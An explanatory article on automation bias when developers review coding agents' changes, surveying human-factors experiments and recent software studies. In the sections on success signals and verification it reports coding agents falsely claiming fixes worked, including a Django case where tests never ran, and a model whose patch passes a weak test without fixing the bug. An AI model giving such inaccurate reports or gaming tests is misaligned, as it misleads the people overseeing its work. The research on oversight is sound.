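# Automation bias in checking the work of automated agents and test suites

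## What is automation bias, and what counts as a success signal?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. The idea comes from research on automated aids in fields like aviation and medicine. It now also matters in software development, where AI systems write code, test it and report the results.

In a hypothetical example, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to make delivery free on orders over €50. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. The agent edits two files, runs the shop's tests, and replies that free delivery now works and that all 212 tests pass. The developer sees the green ticks and approves the change without opening either file. But the shop's policy applies the €50 threshold to the price after any coupon, and the new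 code applies it to the price before the coupon. A customer with a €55 basket and a €10 coupon therefore pays €45 for the goods and still gets free delivery. The tests pass despite this error because none of them includes a coupon.

The tests did pass, but the developer approved work containing a silent defect, which is a fault that none of the checks shown to the reviewer detect.

### Automation bias and complacency

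Automation bias is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes this standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and here the developer relies on the green tick instead of making a search they would otherwise have made.

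Mosier and colleagues divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a pharmacist whose software normally warns about dangerous drug combinations sees no warning and dispenses two drugs that should never be taken together. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. For example, the pharmacist dispenses the dose the software recommends even though the body weight on the patient's chart rules it out.

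The shop's developer approved a faulty code change because nothing flagged the fault, which is an omission error. It would have been a commission error if the developer had tried an order with a coupon, seen it go through with free delivery, and then approved the change because of the agent's claim that free delivery was correct.

Some current definitions fit commission errors better than omission errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". The shop's developer had no contradictory information to discount, because they never looked for any. The report also counts overlooked, unflagged problems as a result of the bias, so the difference is one of wording. But the wording matters for code review, where the contradictory evidence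 is usually in files that nobody has opened.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias concerns what a person bases a decision on, so it can occur even when they monitor closely. A developer who has stopped opening the agent's changes because the last fifty were fine may be complacent. Another developer who opens every file, feels uneasy about a line, and dismisses the unease because the tests pass is showing automation bias. The two often occur together. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

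The term also appears in law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The phrase covers automatic reliance even when it is not excessive.

### How a code change gets checked

A test runs part of a program and checks the result. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which determines whether the output is right. The oracle is usually an expected value written into the test. One of the shop's tests might put a €60 basket into the program and expect a delivery charge of zero. A test suite is the full set of tests for a program.

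The oracle is the hard part, because it needs a source for the right answer. Mughal and Bilal use the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 the correct answer is no, since years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Someone who knows the rule can write "no" into the test. But suppose the function wrongly returns yes, and a person or an AI system writes the test by running the function and recording its output. The test's expected answer is then wrong, and the test will pass as long as the fault remains. As Mughal and Bilal point out, an oracle taken from existing code can catch later changes to that code but not a bug already in it.

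Developers rarely put a change straight into the main version of a program. They open a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Whenever someone submits new code, a continuous integration service builds the program and runs automated checks, including the test suite. In code review, someone other than the author examines the change and approves it or asks for corrections. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists separate tabs where the reviewer can see the description and discussion, the history of the change, the check results, the changed lines and the findings of automated review tools.

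Many projects require some of this. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, common merge rules require at least one approving review and a pass on every required check, and the merge button stays disabled until both are met. The shop's change would satisfy both rules. The review rule can confirm that someone clicked "approve", but not that they read anything.

Code review can also miss some of an agent's actions, even if the reviewer reads every changed line. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, notes that actions such as running a command or reading a secret may never appear in a code change.

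### The success signals

A success signal is any automated indication that work is correct or finished. In agent-written software, the four most important are passing tests, the agent's own report, an AI reviewer's approval, and the absence of any warning.

How much passing tests are worth depends heavily on where they came from, even though they look like the most objective of the four signals. If the shop's staff wrote their 212 tests before the agent started work, and the agent left them alone, those tests are external evidence, meaning evidence about the work that the agent did not produce or select. Often, though, the agent writes the tests along with the code. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests no longer count as independent evidence, and that the user must now also check that they capture what the user wanted.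 For example, an agent that takes the €50 threshold to apply before coupons will write a test that expects the same.

An agent's self-report is its account of what it did and what the result was. Developers rarely follow an agent action by action, so this account often becomes their main source on what changed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a user asked an agent to repair a database that kept failing because of missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said this ensured they would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user challenged it. The code turned out to discard every database command it was given, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had made an edit, but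 its claim that the edit solved the problem was false.

An AI reviewer is a second AI system that reads a change and comments on it or approves it. Its approval can be external evidence. But if the reviewer relies mainly on the first agent's description of the change, its approval is weaker evidence than it appears, because the first agent selected the material being judged.

The absence of a warning is the easiest signal to overlook, because nothing appears on the screen. Silence can mean that the work has no fault, but it can equally mean that no check covers the fault or that the relevant check never ran. In *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, Enoiu (2026) describes one form of over-reliance as assuming that a testing agent will ask for human help when it needs it. An agent's silence is a signal only to someone who makes this assumption. The paper is conceptual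 and offers no data on how often people do so.

### Three questions to ask of a signal

How much any of these signals should reassure a developer depends on whether the check was run as reported, whether it could distinguish correct work from incorrect work, and whether a person still looks at the work afterwards.

**Was the check run as reported?** *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) uses a sensible minimum standard for what counts as a check. Once the work exists, the agent must actively obtain evidence about at least one requirement, for instance by running a test, executing the program on a concrete input or inspecting the file it produced. Remarking that the work "looks correct" or declaring the task complete does not qualify.

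Starting a test is not enough either, because it may never reach the code it is meant to exercise. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, distinguishes requesting a check from reaching that code. In one of Gao's cases, an agent repairing Django, a widely used framework for building websites, broke a function that the test runner needed in order to start. Neither of the two requested groups of tests reached its target, so there was no result, but the agent still claimed a fix. When Gao supplied the original function during start-up only, the target tests ran on the agent's code and failed.

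**Could the check distinguish correct work from incorrect work?** A check can run exactly as reported and still be unable to expose the fault. Another of Gao's Django cases involved the "flush" command, which immediately sends out text that a program has been holding back. The task was to make an explicit flush command pass through to the underlying output. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked only whether the underlying output had been flushed at any point. One model, Qwen3-Coder, didn't fix the explicit command but made every write trigger a flush, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called flush, Qwen's version failed. It also crashed on a type of output that had worked before the change. A second model, Devstral, fixed the command correctly and also passed the official test.

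Researchers who study automated repair call both versions plausible patches, meaning code changes that pass the available tests, whether or not they are correct. Gao's example covers a single issue and two fairly small models, so it doesn't show how common such patches are. It does show that a good repair and a bad one can pass the same tests, in which case those tests can't distinguish them.

The useful property here is test strength, the share of wrong changes that a test suite rejects. Suppose the shop has two tests for delivery charges, one with a €60 basket that should ship free and one with a €40 basket that should cost €4.90 to ship. The €40 test rejects a wrong version of the code that gives everybody free delivery, and the €60 test rejects one that charges everybody. A third wrong version ignores coupons and passes both tests. The tests reject two of these three versions, so their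 strength against them is two thirds. Adding two hundred tests of the login page would not change that.

A success signal may change whether a person still checks the work afterwards. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026), developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, though several added that this depends on how good the tests are. A person who looks only when a test fails adds no protection against silent defects, which by definition pass the tests.

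Looking also requires more than being present. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did, such as reading code or running it) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). The three may not match. The shop's developer could spend ten minutes placing orders without a coupon on a test version of the site, and become more confident without learning whether coupon orders work.

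### When reliance is a bias

Relying on a success signal is a bias only when people trust it more than it warrants. Nobody can re-examine everything, and a good test suite is meant to let people stop checking by hand what the tests already check.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises three terms from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, disuse is neglect of it, often after too many false alarms, and appropriate reliance is trust that matches the aid's actual reliability. A developer who rereads every line of a change that corrects one misspelt word on a help page is closer to disuse than to diligence, because approving the change unread would do very little harm even if the same misspelling remained two lines down.

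The delivery change, by contrast, affects what customers pay, and a minute's search of the test suite for the word "coupon" would have shown that the tests did not cover coupons. The passing tests therefore did not justify approving the change unread, even if the code had happened to be right. A developer can also check with reasonable care and still miss a rare fault, so a missed fault does not by itself prove bias or complacency.

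People do adjust how closely they check. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, who described checking less when the stakes seemed low, they trusted the system, they were short of time or the task did not interest them. Low stakes and well-founded trust are good reasons to check less. Lack of time makes checking harder without making the signal more reliable, and boredom does not justify checking less.

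## What did earlier research on automated aids find?

In most experiments on automation bias, people work in a simulated cockpit or control room with an automated aid that is usually right, and researchers observe what they do when it is wrong. Much of the early work came from aviation, where computers were taking over instrument monitoring from pilots.

### Errors with and without an aid

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, and a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes,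 people with a constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with a changing one. Some of the constant routines were poor throughout, so the steadiness of the aid seems to have mattered as well as its quality. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The instructions warned that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and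 the map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while people without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were omission errors. Commission errors were more common. People with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one participant followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

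When Skitka asked the students afterwards how reliable the aid had been, they underestimated it. On average, they estimated that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Someone who believes that an aid misses one event in five has good reason to watch the gauges. The students may have trusted the aid more at the start, before they noticed any failures, but overestimating it is at best part of the explanation.

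Overall, people with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for people without it. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found a similar trade-off in an air traffic control task. People with an aid were more accurate than people working manually when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. An imperfect aid can therefore reduce total errors while making people worse at catching what it misses.

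Experts have this problem too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down because of the message, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

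### The attentional account

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains these errors mainly through attention. People with several tasks can't attend fully to all of them. Manual tasks, such as steering, go wrong as soon as people neglect them, while the automated task continues by itself, so people shift their attention to the manual tasks. This explains why complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and why the participants in the 1993 experiment did well when monitoring was their only job.

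The shift then reinforces itself through a feedback loop, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Each time the aid gives correct advice, the person trusts it more and so checks it less. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less has no bad consequences, so the person learns that it is safe and checks even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and in the 2012 experiments a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. But the more reliable the aid, the longer the loop runs before a failure interrupts it.

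When the aid fails to flag a problem or gives wrong advice, the person is no longer paying enough attention to the information that would reveal the failure. The strength of this effect depends on the person, the situation and the aid.

The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. An attentional account helps explain this, because a pilot's skill in reading a gauge helps only when the pilot attends to the gauge. The review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although some kinds of training have reduced particular errors.

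A rival explanation for commission errors is that people take in the contrary evidence but decide that the computer is probably right. Error counts alone can't distinguish this from inattention, since the person makes the same error in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers had to record what people looked at before they decided.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues did this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the cause. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The computer logged every click. The researchers had worked out which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could tell whether a participant had opened enough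 of them.

In earlier experiments with this kind of simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not verified it properly, which fits ordinary complacency.

The first of the 2012 experiments involved 56 engineering students, who trained for a full session, passed a test on the system and received an explicit warning to check the aid's diagnoses. Fourteen then worked without an aid and 42 worked with one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Despite the training and warning, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly.

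Of the 18 who missed the error, eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as if they had noticed that something did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people keep up the routine of checking but stop processing what they see.

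Viewing time is indirect evidence, and eleven people is a small group, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had opened and how those readings related to each other. The results suggested that commission errors can occur when people check incompletely, see the contradiction but discount it, or look at the contradictory readings without taking them in. The rival explanation therefore accounts for some errors but not all of them.

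In the first experiment, people with an aid also completed a smaller share of the necessary checks when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% for the simplest faults, which needed two readings, and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect. The drop was concentrated among people whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. Most of them still opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. The overall decline was small, but it affected the checks needed to tell two possible diagnoses apart.

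In code review, a record of opened files is therefore weak evidence of a careful check. A developer can scroll through every changed line of the shop's delivery code, as quickly as through the last fifty changes, without noticing that the code compares the €50 threshold with the wrong price.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Research on warning systems distinguishes between compliance and reliance, terms that Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, take from Meyer. Compliance means acting on a warning. Reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no precautions because the system indicates that all is well. A developer who investigates a failing test is complying, and one who approves a change because the tests pass is relying. Reliance is therefore the closest match in this research to trusting a passing test suite.

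The distinction matters because experience can change one response without changing the other. Bahner and colleagues trained 24 students on the life-support simulation and warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenters made sure they found out. During the main test, participants who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings per minute in quiet periods, compared with 14 for the rest. The first time the aid failed to raise the alarm for a fault, 18% of them missed the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning.

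That difference had nearly disappeared by the second silent fault, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group missed. Experiencing one failure of the aid apparently made the warned group better at catching silent faults, which the verbal warning had not done. The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap on the first fault is large.

Participants did not apply this lesson to the aid's diagnoses. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of them followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Researchers still disagree about whether compliance and reliance are fully independent, but these results suggest that people judge each of an aid's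 functions separately. By analogy, a developer who has caught a coding agent in a false explanation may be suspicious of its next explanation but still accept a passing test run without question.

Missed faults are also harder to discover than false alarms. People usually recognize a false alarm when they investigate and find nothing wrong, but they notice a missed fault only when it causes visible trouble. In the simulation, that took minutes, and the experimenters pointed out misses during training. The shop's coupon error could cost money for months before anyone connected it with the test run that missed it.

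### Inspecting after a machine

In the cockpit and life-support studies, people monitored a process and an aid together. A developer who reviews an agent's change is in a slightly different position, because the machine has already checked the work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied that arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?*, using images of circuit boards.

Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board a participant uncovered. Half the students worked alone. The others saw red marks around the defects and believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards before them and made the marks. In fact, the researchers had staged the inspection and placed the marks themselves.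 They marked every defect in the first 240 images, but left five of the 24 defects in the last 80 images unmarked.

Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students who followed the robot found 3.3. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much of the boards they uncovered, how long they searched, how much effort they reported or how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues had expected social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. They found no sign of it in their measures of effort, so they suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at defects without noticing them, like the participants in the life-support simulation. The evidence that the groups differed in how many defects they found is modest, because the reported p-value of 0.029 corresponds to a one-sided test, which considers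 only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

Skitka's data offer more direct evidence for shared responsibility. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation, and students may have said so because they had noticed they were relying on the aid.

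Adding a second person doesn't necessarily restore the lost attention. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than 48 people working alone with the same aid. However, the second member of each pair was also solving multiplication problems, which divided that person's attention. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated medical images one after the other, with no other task. Second inspectors who could see the first person's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors had. Even so, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

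Suppose two inspectors each find 70% of faults. If they work independently, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults, so together they find 91%. If the second inspector tends to overlook the same faults as the first, or pays less attention because someone has already checked, together they find between 70% and 91%. The same applies when the first inspector is a machine.

### When faults are rare

A machine that checks first also leaves fewer errors for people to find. Cymek describes the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Breast cancer screening is a standard example, with only three to five cancers in every thousand cases. Airport security is another, and some checkpoints insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray display so that screeners see weapons more often.

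The effect could also explain the result of the circuit-board experiment. Students who worked alone had to find all 96 defects themselves. Students who followed the robot had only five unmarked defects to find, all in the last quarter, after 240 images with none. This rarity could have lowered their detection rate even if working with a partner had no effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

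The two also occur together in software. If 20 of every 100 changes contain a fault and the tests catch 18 of them, two of the 82 changes that pass are faulty. A reviewer who sees only passing changes would then find a fault in one change out of 41, compared with one in five without the tests. A stronger test suite makes the remaining faults even rarer, and so probably harder for a person to notice.

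These results don't justify weaker tests, because students did far better with the robot than alone. Students working alone missed about a fifth of all defects. The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96, and the students who inspected after it found 3.3 of the remaining five on average, for a total of about 94 if they left the correct marks in place. But that total is lower than it would be if people inspected as well after a machine as they do without one.

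### How far the results apply to software

The most obvious difference is pace. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not anyone had responded, while a code change stays where it is until someone approves it. Time pressure makes decisions worse, according to a separate paper that shares its main title, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, with Manzey's. Developers with time to think should therefore avoid some of the errors that students made in simulators. Time alone does not solve the problem, however. The students in the circuit board study moved to the next images when they were ready, and those who followed the robot still found fewer of the unmarked defects.

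Competing work probably matters more. The 1993 experiment found no complacency effect when monitoring was the only task, which suggests that a developer who sets aside half an hour to review one change is less prone to complacency than one who glances at it while writing something else. The circuit-board result is also a reason for caution here, since those students had no other task.

A third difference is that software is harder to check. Laboratory participants could easily get perfect evidence, from gauges that were always right or life-support readings that were a click away. The shop's developer had nothing comparable on the screen. To discover the fault, they would have had to think of coupons, look up the policy, and either read the code with that case in mind or place a test order. If some people skip a check in a simulator because it takes two extra steps, more will probably skip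 a check that they must first think of. However, developers can rerun a program as often as they like, ask a colleague what the policy is, and often reverse a bad change, which the students could not do.

The laboratory percentages should not be applied to developers' work with coding agents. The 18 of 42 people who followed a wrong diagnosis were seeing the aid's first error, which the researchers had placed after a long run of correct answers to catch them out. Developers who use coding agents every day see them fail often, and most people in the life-support simulation watched more closely after noticing a single failure. But this protection depends on noticing failures, and developers who see an agent crash or break the build learn to expect those problems rather than silent defects.

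## Do people miss more faults when the tests pass?

In controlled experiments, people often approve faulty code that has passed its tests. It is harder to show that seeing a passing result makes them miss more faults, because that requires a comparison with people who judge the same code without seeing a test result.

### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake et al., October 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday work with a coding agent. Thirty-six participants, most of whom rated their Python as intermediate, each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. For each task, they read a list of requirements and asked the agent to write one function. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of hidden checks before they could submit it. The instructions said that these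 checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect but passed the checks. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had performed, and then did three more.

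One silent-defect task had no usable outcome, which left 71 cases. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%) and missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43.

One task, on billing, illustrates why a check can fail to expose a fault. The agent had to write a function that works out what a member owes. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges count for nothing. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some invented amounts, three possible tests give these results:

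| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of €40 | €40 | €40 |
| An approved charge of €40 and a cancelled charge of €25 | €40 | €40 |
| An approved charge of €40 and a refund of €40 | €0 | €40 |

Someone who reruns an example without a refund gets the right answer every time. The second test takes more thought because it covers cancellations, one of the special cases in the requirements, but the faulty code handles those correctly. Only the third test exposes the fault. A participant could also find it by reading the code with refunds in mind.

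### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of what participants typed, ran and opened to trace how far the checking went in each of the 71 cases.

| Stage reached | All cases (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
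| Recognized the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

In six of the 43 failures, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23 they made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In five they tested a plausible risk that was not the real one. In another five they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Of the 28 successes, 26 went through every stage in the table and two succeeded in other ways, such as reading and editing the code directly.

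The kind of inattention Manzey saw in the life-support simulation, where people opened the right readings without taking them in, could therefore explain only a small share of these failures. In 29 of the 43, participants never checked a risk specific to the task. One participant said of the supplied tests and the hidden checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the requirements mentioned capital and small letters but the supplied example never mixed them, and found the defect by trying a mixture.

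The researchers inferred these counts from visible actions, so a participant who silently thought through the refund rule and got it wrong would look the same as one who never considered it.

The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose for the six tasks. Participants fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping bookings for the same room, but its code also merged a class that ended at ten o'clock with one that started at ten. Only one of 12 participants fixed that defect, even though they spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task, compared with 6.1 on billing.

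### Confidence and feedback

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when the defect remained and 4.30 when they had fixed it, so high confidence was weak evidence that the code was right.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed only one of their two silent defects rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding and repairing a fault may have made them feel more thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others, but the longer time includes the repair.

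Participants did better after seeing their first results, fixing 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check, which more than nine in ten did in both rounds. The clearest change was in how often they recognized a defect when they had produced evidence that revealed it, which rose from 11 of 15 cases to 19 of 20. More of them also checked a relevant risk, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

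The feedback may have caused this improvement, much as experiencing a missed alarm made people more watchful in Bahner's experiment. But everyone received feedback, so practice could also explain it. Participants may also have worked out what the experiment was about. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Participants' confidence hardly changed.

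A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. One would expect this difference if a single success is enough to restore trust, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The evidence is still weak. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the p-value of 0.046 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's figures also disagree slightly. It gives an overall success rate of 40% after a visible failure, which would be 14 of the 35 cases, but the counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. The 40% rate was almost the same as the 39% for silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. This comparison is also flawed, because half of the "before" cases were in the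 second round, when participants had already met a visible failure in the first.

### What this design cannot show

To measure the effect of a passing result, researchers would need to give two groups the same faulty code and show a pass to only one of them. Dissanayake and colleagues required everyone to obtain a pass, so they had no group without one for comparison. The 43 failures show that people can miss faults despite a warning that the checks are basic, but not how many of those faults people would have found with no checks. Some of the defects may have been hard to see.

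The tasks with failing checks can't fill this gap. Participants readily identified the faults in those tasks, but the comment that came with the failure described what was wrong. The faults were also cruder. In the billing task, for example, the failing version returned an empty result, while the silent version returned a believable total. The two conditions therefore differed in the fault, the test result and whether participants had to search for the fault.

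Participants may have been more careful than usual because smart glasses recorded where they looked and they had been explicitly warned about the checks. But they may also have been less careful because nobody would lose money over a wrong bill. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Wrong patches that pass every test

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) studied repair tools that predate today's coding agents. These tools search for a code change that makes a program's failing tests pass. Forty student developers each tried to fix four real bugs in open-source Java projects, with about 30 minutes for each bug. For one bug, they had only the project's tests. For the other three, they also received a suggested patch, which was either correct or passed all the tests without properly fixing the bug. The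 researchers did not tell participants which kind of patch they had, but warned them that passing all the tests does not necessarily mean a bug is fixed.

| What participants submitted | No suggestion (40 sessions) | Wrong suggestion that passes (40 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| A correct patch | 15 | 8 |
| A wrong patch that passes the tests | 6 | 27 |
| A patch that fails the tests | 4 | 2 |
| Nothing | 15 | 3 |

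The wrong suggestion led to 21 more wrong patches that passed the tests. Only seven of these correspond to a drop in correct patches, which is statistically uncertain (p = 0.06), and twelve correspond to sessions that would otherwise have ended with no patch. A wrong patch that passes is still more harmful than no patch, because the test stops failing and no longer warns of the bug.

Participants worked on the bugs rather than simply accepting the wrong suggestions. They spent about 23 minutes on a bug with a wrong suggestion and 25 on a bug with none, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rated the wrong suggestions lower (6.05 out of 10) than the correct ones from the repair tools (8.75). One wrote, "I have this suspicion that the patch was not correct". Many participants thus had some sense that a suggestion was worse, yet in 27 of 40 sessions they submitted a wrong patch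 that passed the tests. For those who suspected a problem, submitting the patch resembles a commission error more than an omission error, although a vague suspicion is weaker than clear contrary evidence.

The experiment measures the effect of a wrong patch that passes the tests, compared with no patch, so it can't separate the influence of the passing tests from the convenience of having an answer already written. Separating the two would have required giving some participants wrong patches without test results. Correct suggestions helped a great deal, and participants who received them submitted a correct patch 93% of the time.

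Other results from the same field suggest that how patches are presented matters. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues gave developers five patches for a bug, all of which passed the tests but only one of which was correct. These developers produced no more correct fixes than a group without patches, and were no faster. In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020), by contrast, developers narrowed down the candidate patches by answering a tool's questions about them. Even when every candidate was wrong, they correctly repaired 27% more bugs than developers with no patches. That study had only 30 participants in three groups, but it suggests that having to examine patches, even wrong ones, can help people understand a bug.

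### Judging the test itself

A developer who doubts a passing test can look at the result it checks for. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition a result must meet, so it can serve as a test oracle. In the study, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, saw correct functions with AI-written assertions and judged whether each assertion described the function correctly.

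Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

In the most extreme example, a function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1. The wrong assertion kept duplicates from the first list, giving 1, 1 as the expected result. Only 10% of the participants who saw it recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion recognized that it was right.

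A follow-up study in which ten developers thought aloud suggests a possible reason. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually worked through an example that would break it (18 of 29 cases), but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. The refund test in the billing task is one such example. If people mostly look for these examples once they are suspicious, a passing result could make them less suspicious and so lead them to try fewer. Neither experiment tested this directly.

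Written explanations did not help overall. Participants who saw a comment that left out one of an assertion's conditions were less accurate than those who saw an exact comment, and more confident than those who saw no comment.

The study had no human-written assertions for comparison and did not show participants any test results. The researchers suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI-written material, or that proving a statement wrong may be harder than confirming it. The second explanation would apply equally to a colleague's tests. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models, so the results are better evidence about people's judgment than about how often AI systems now write bad tests.

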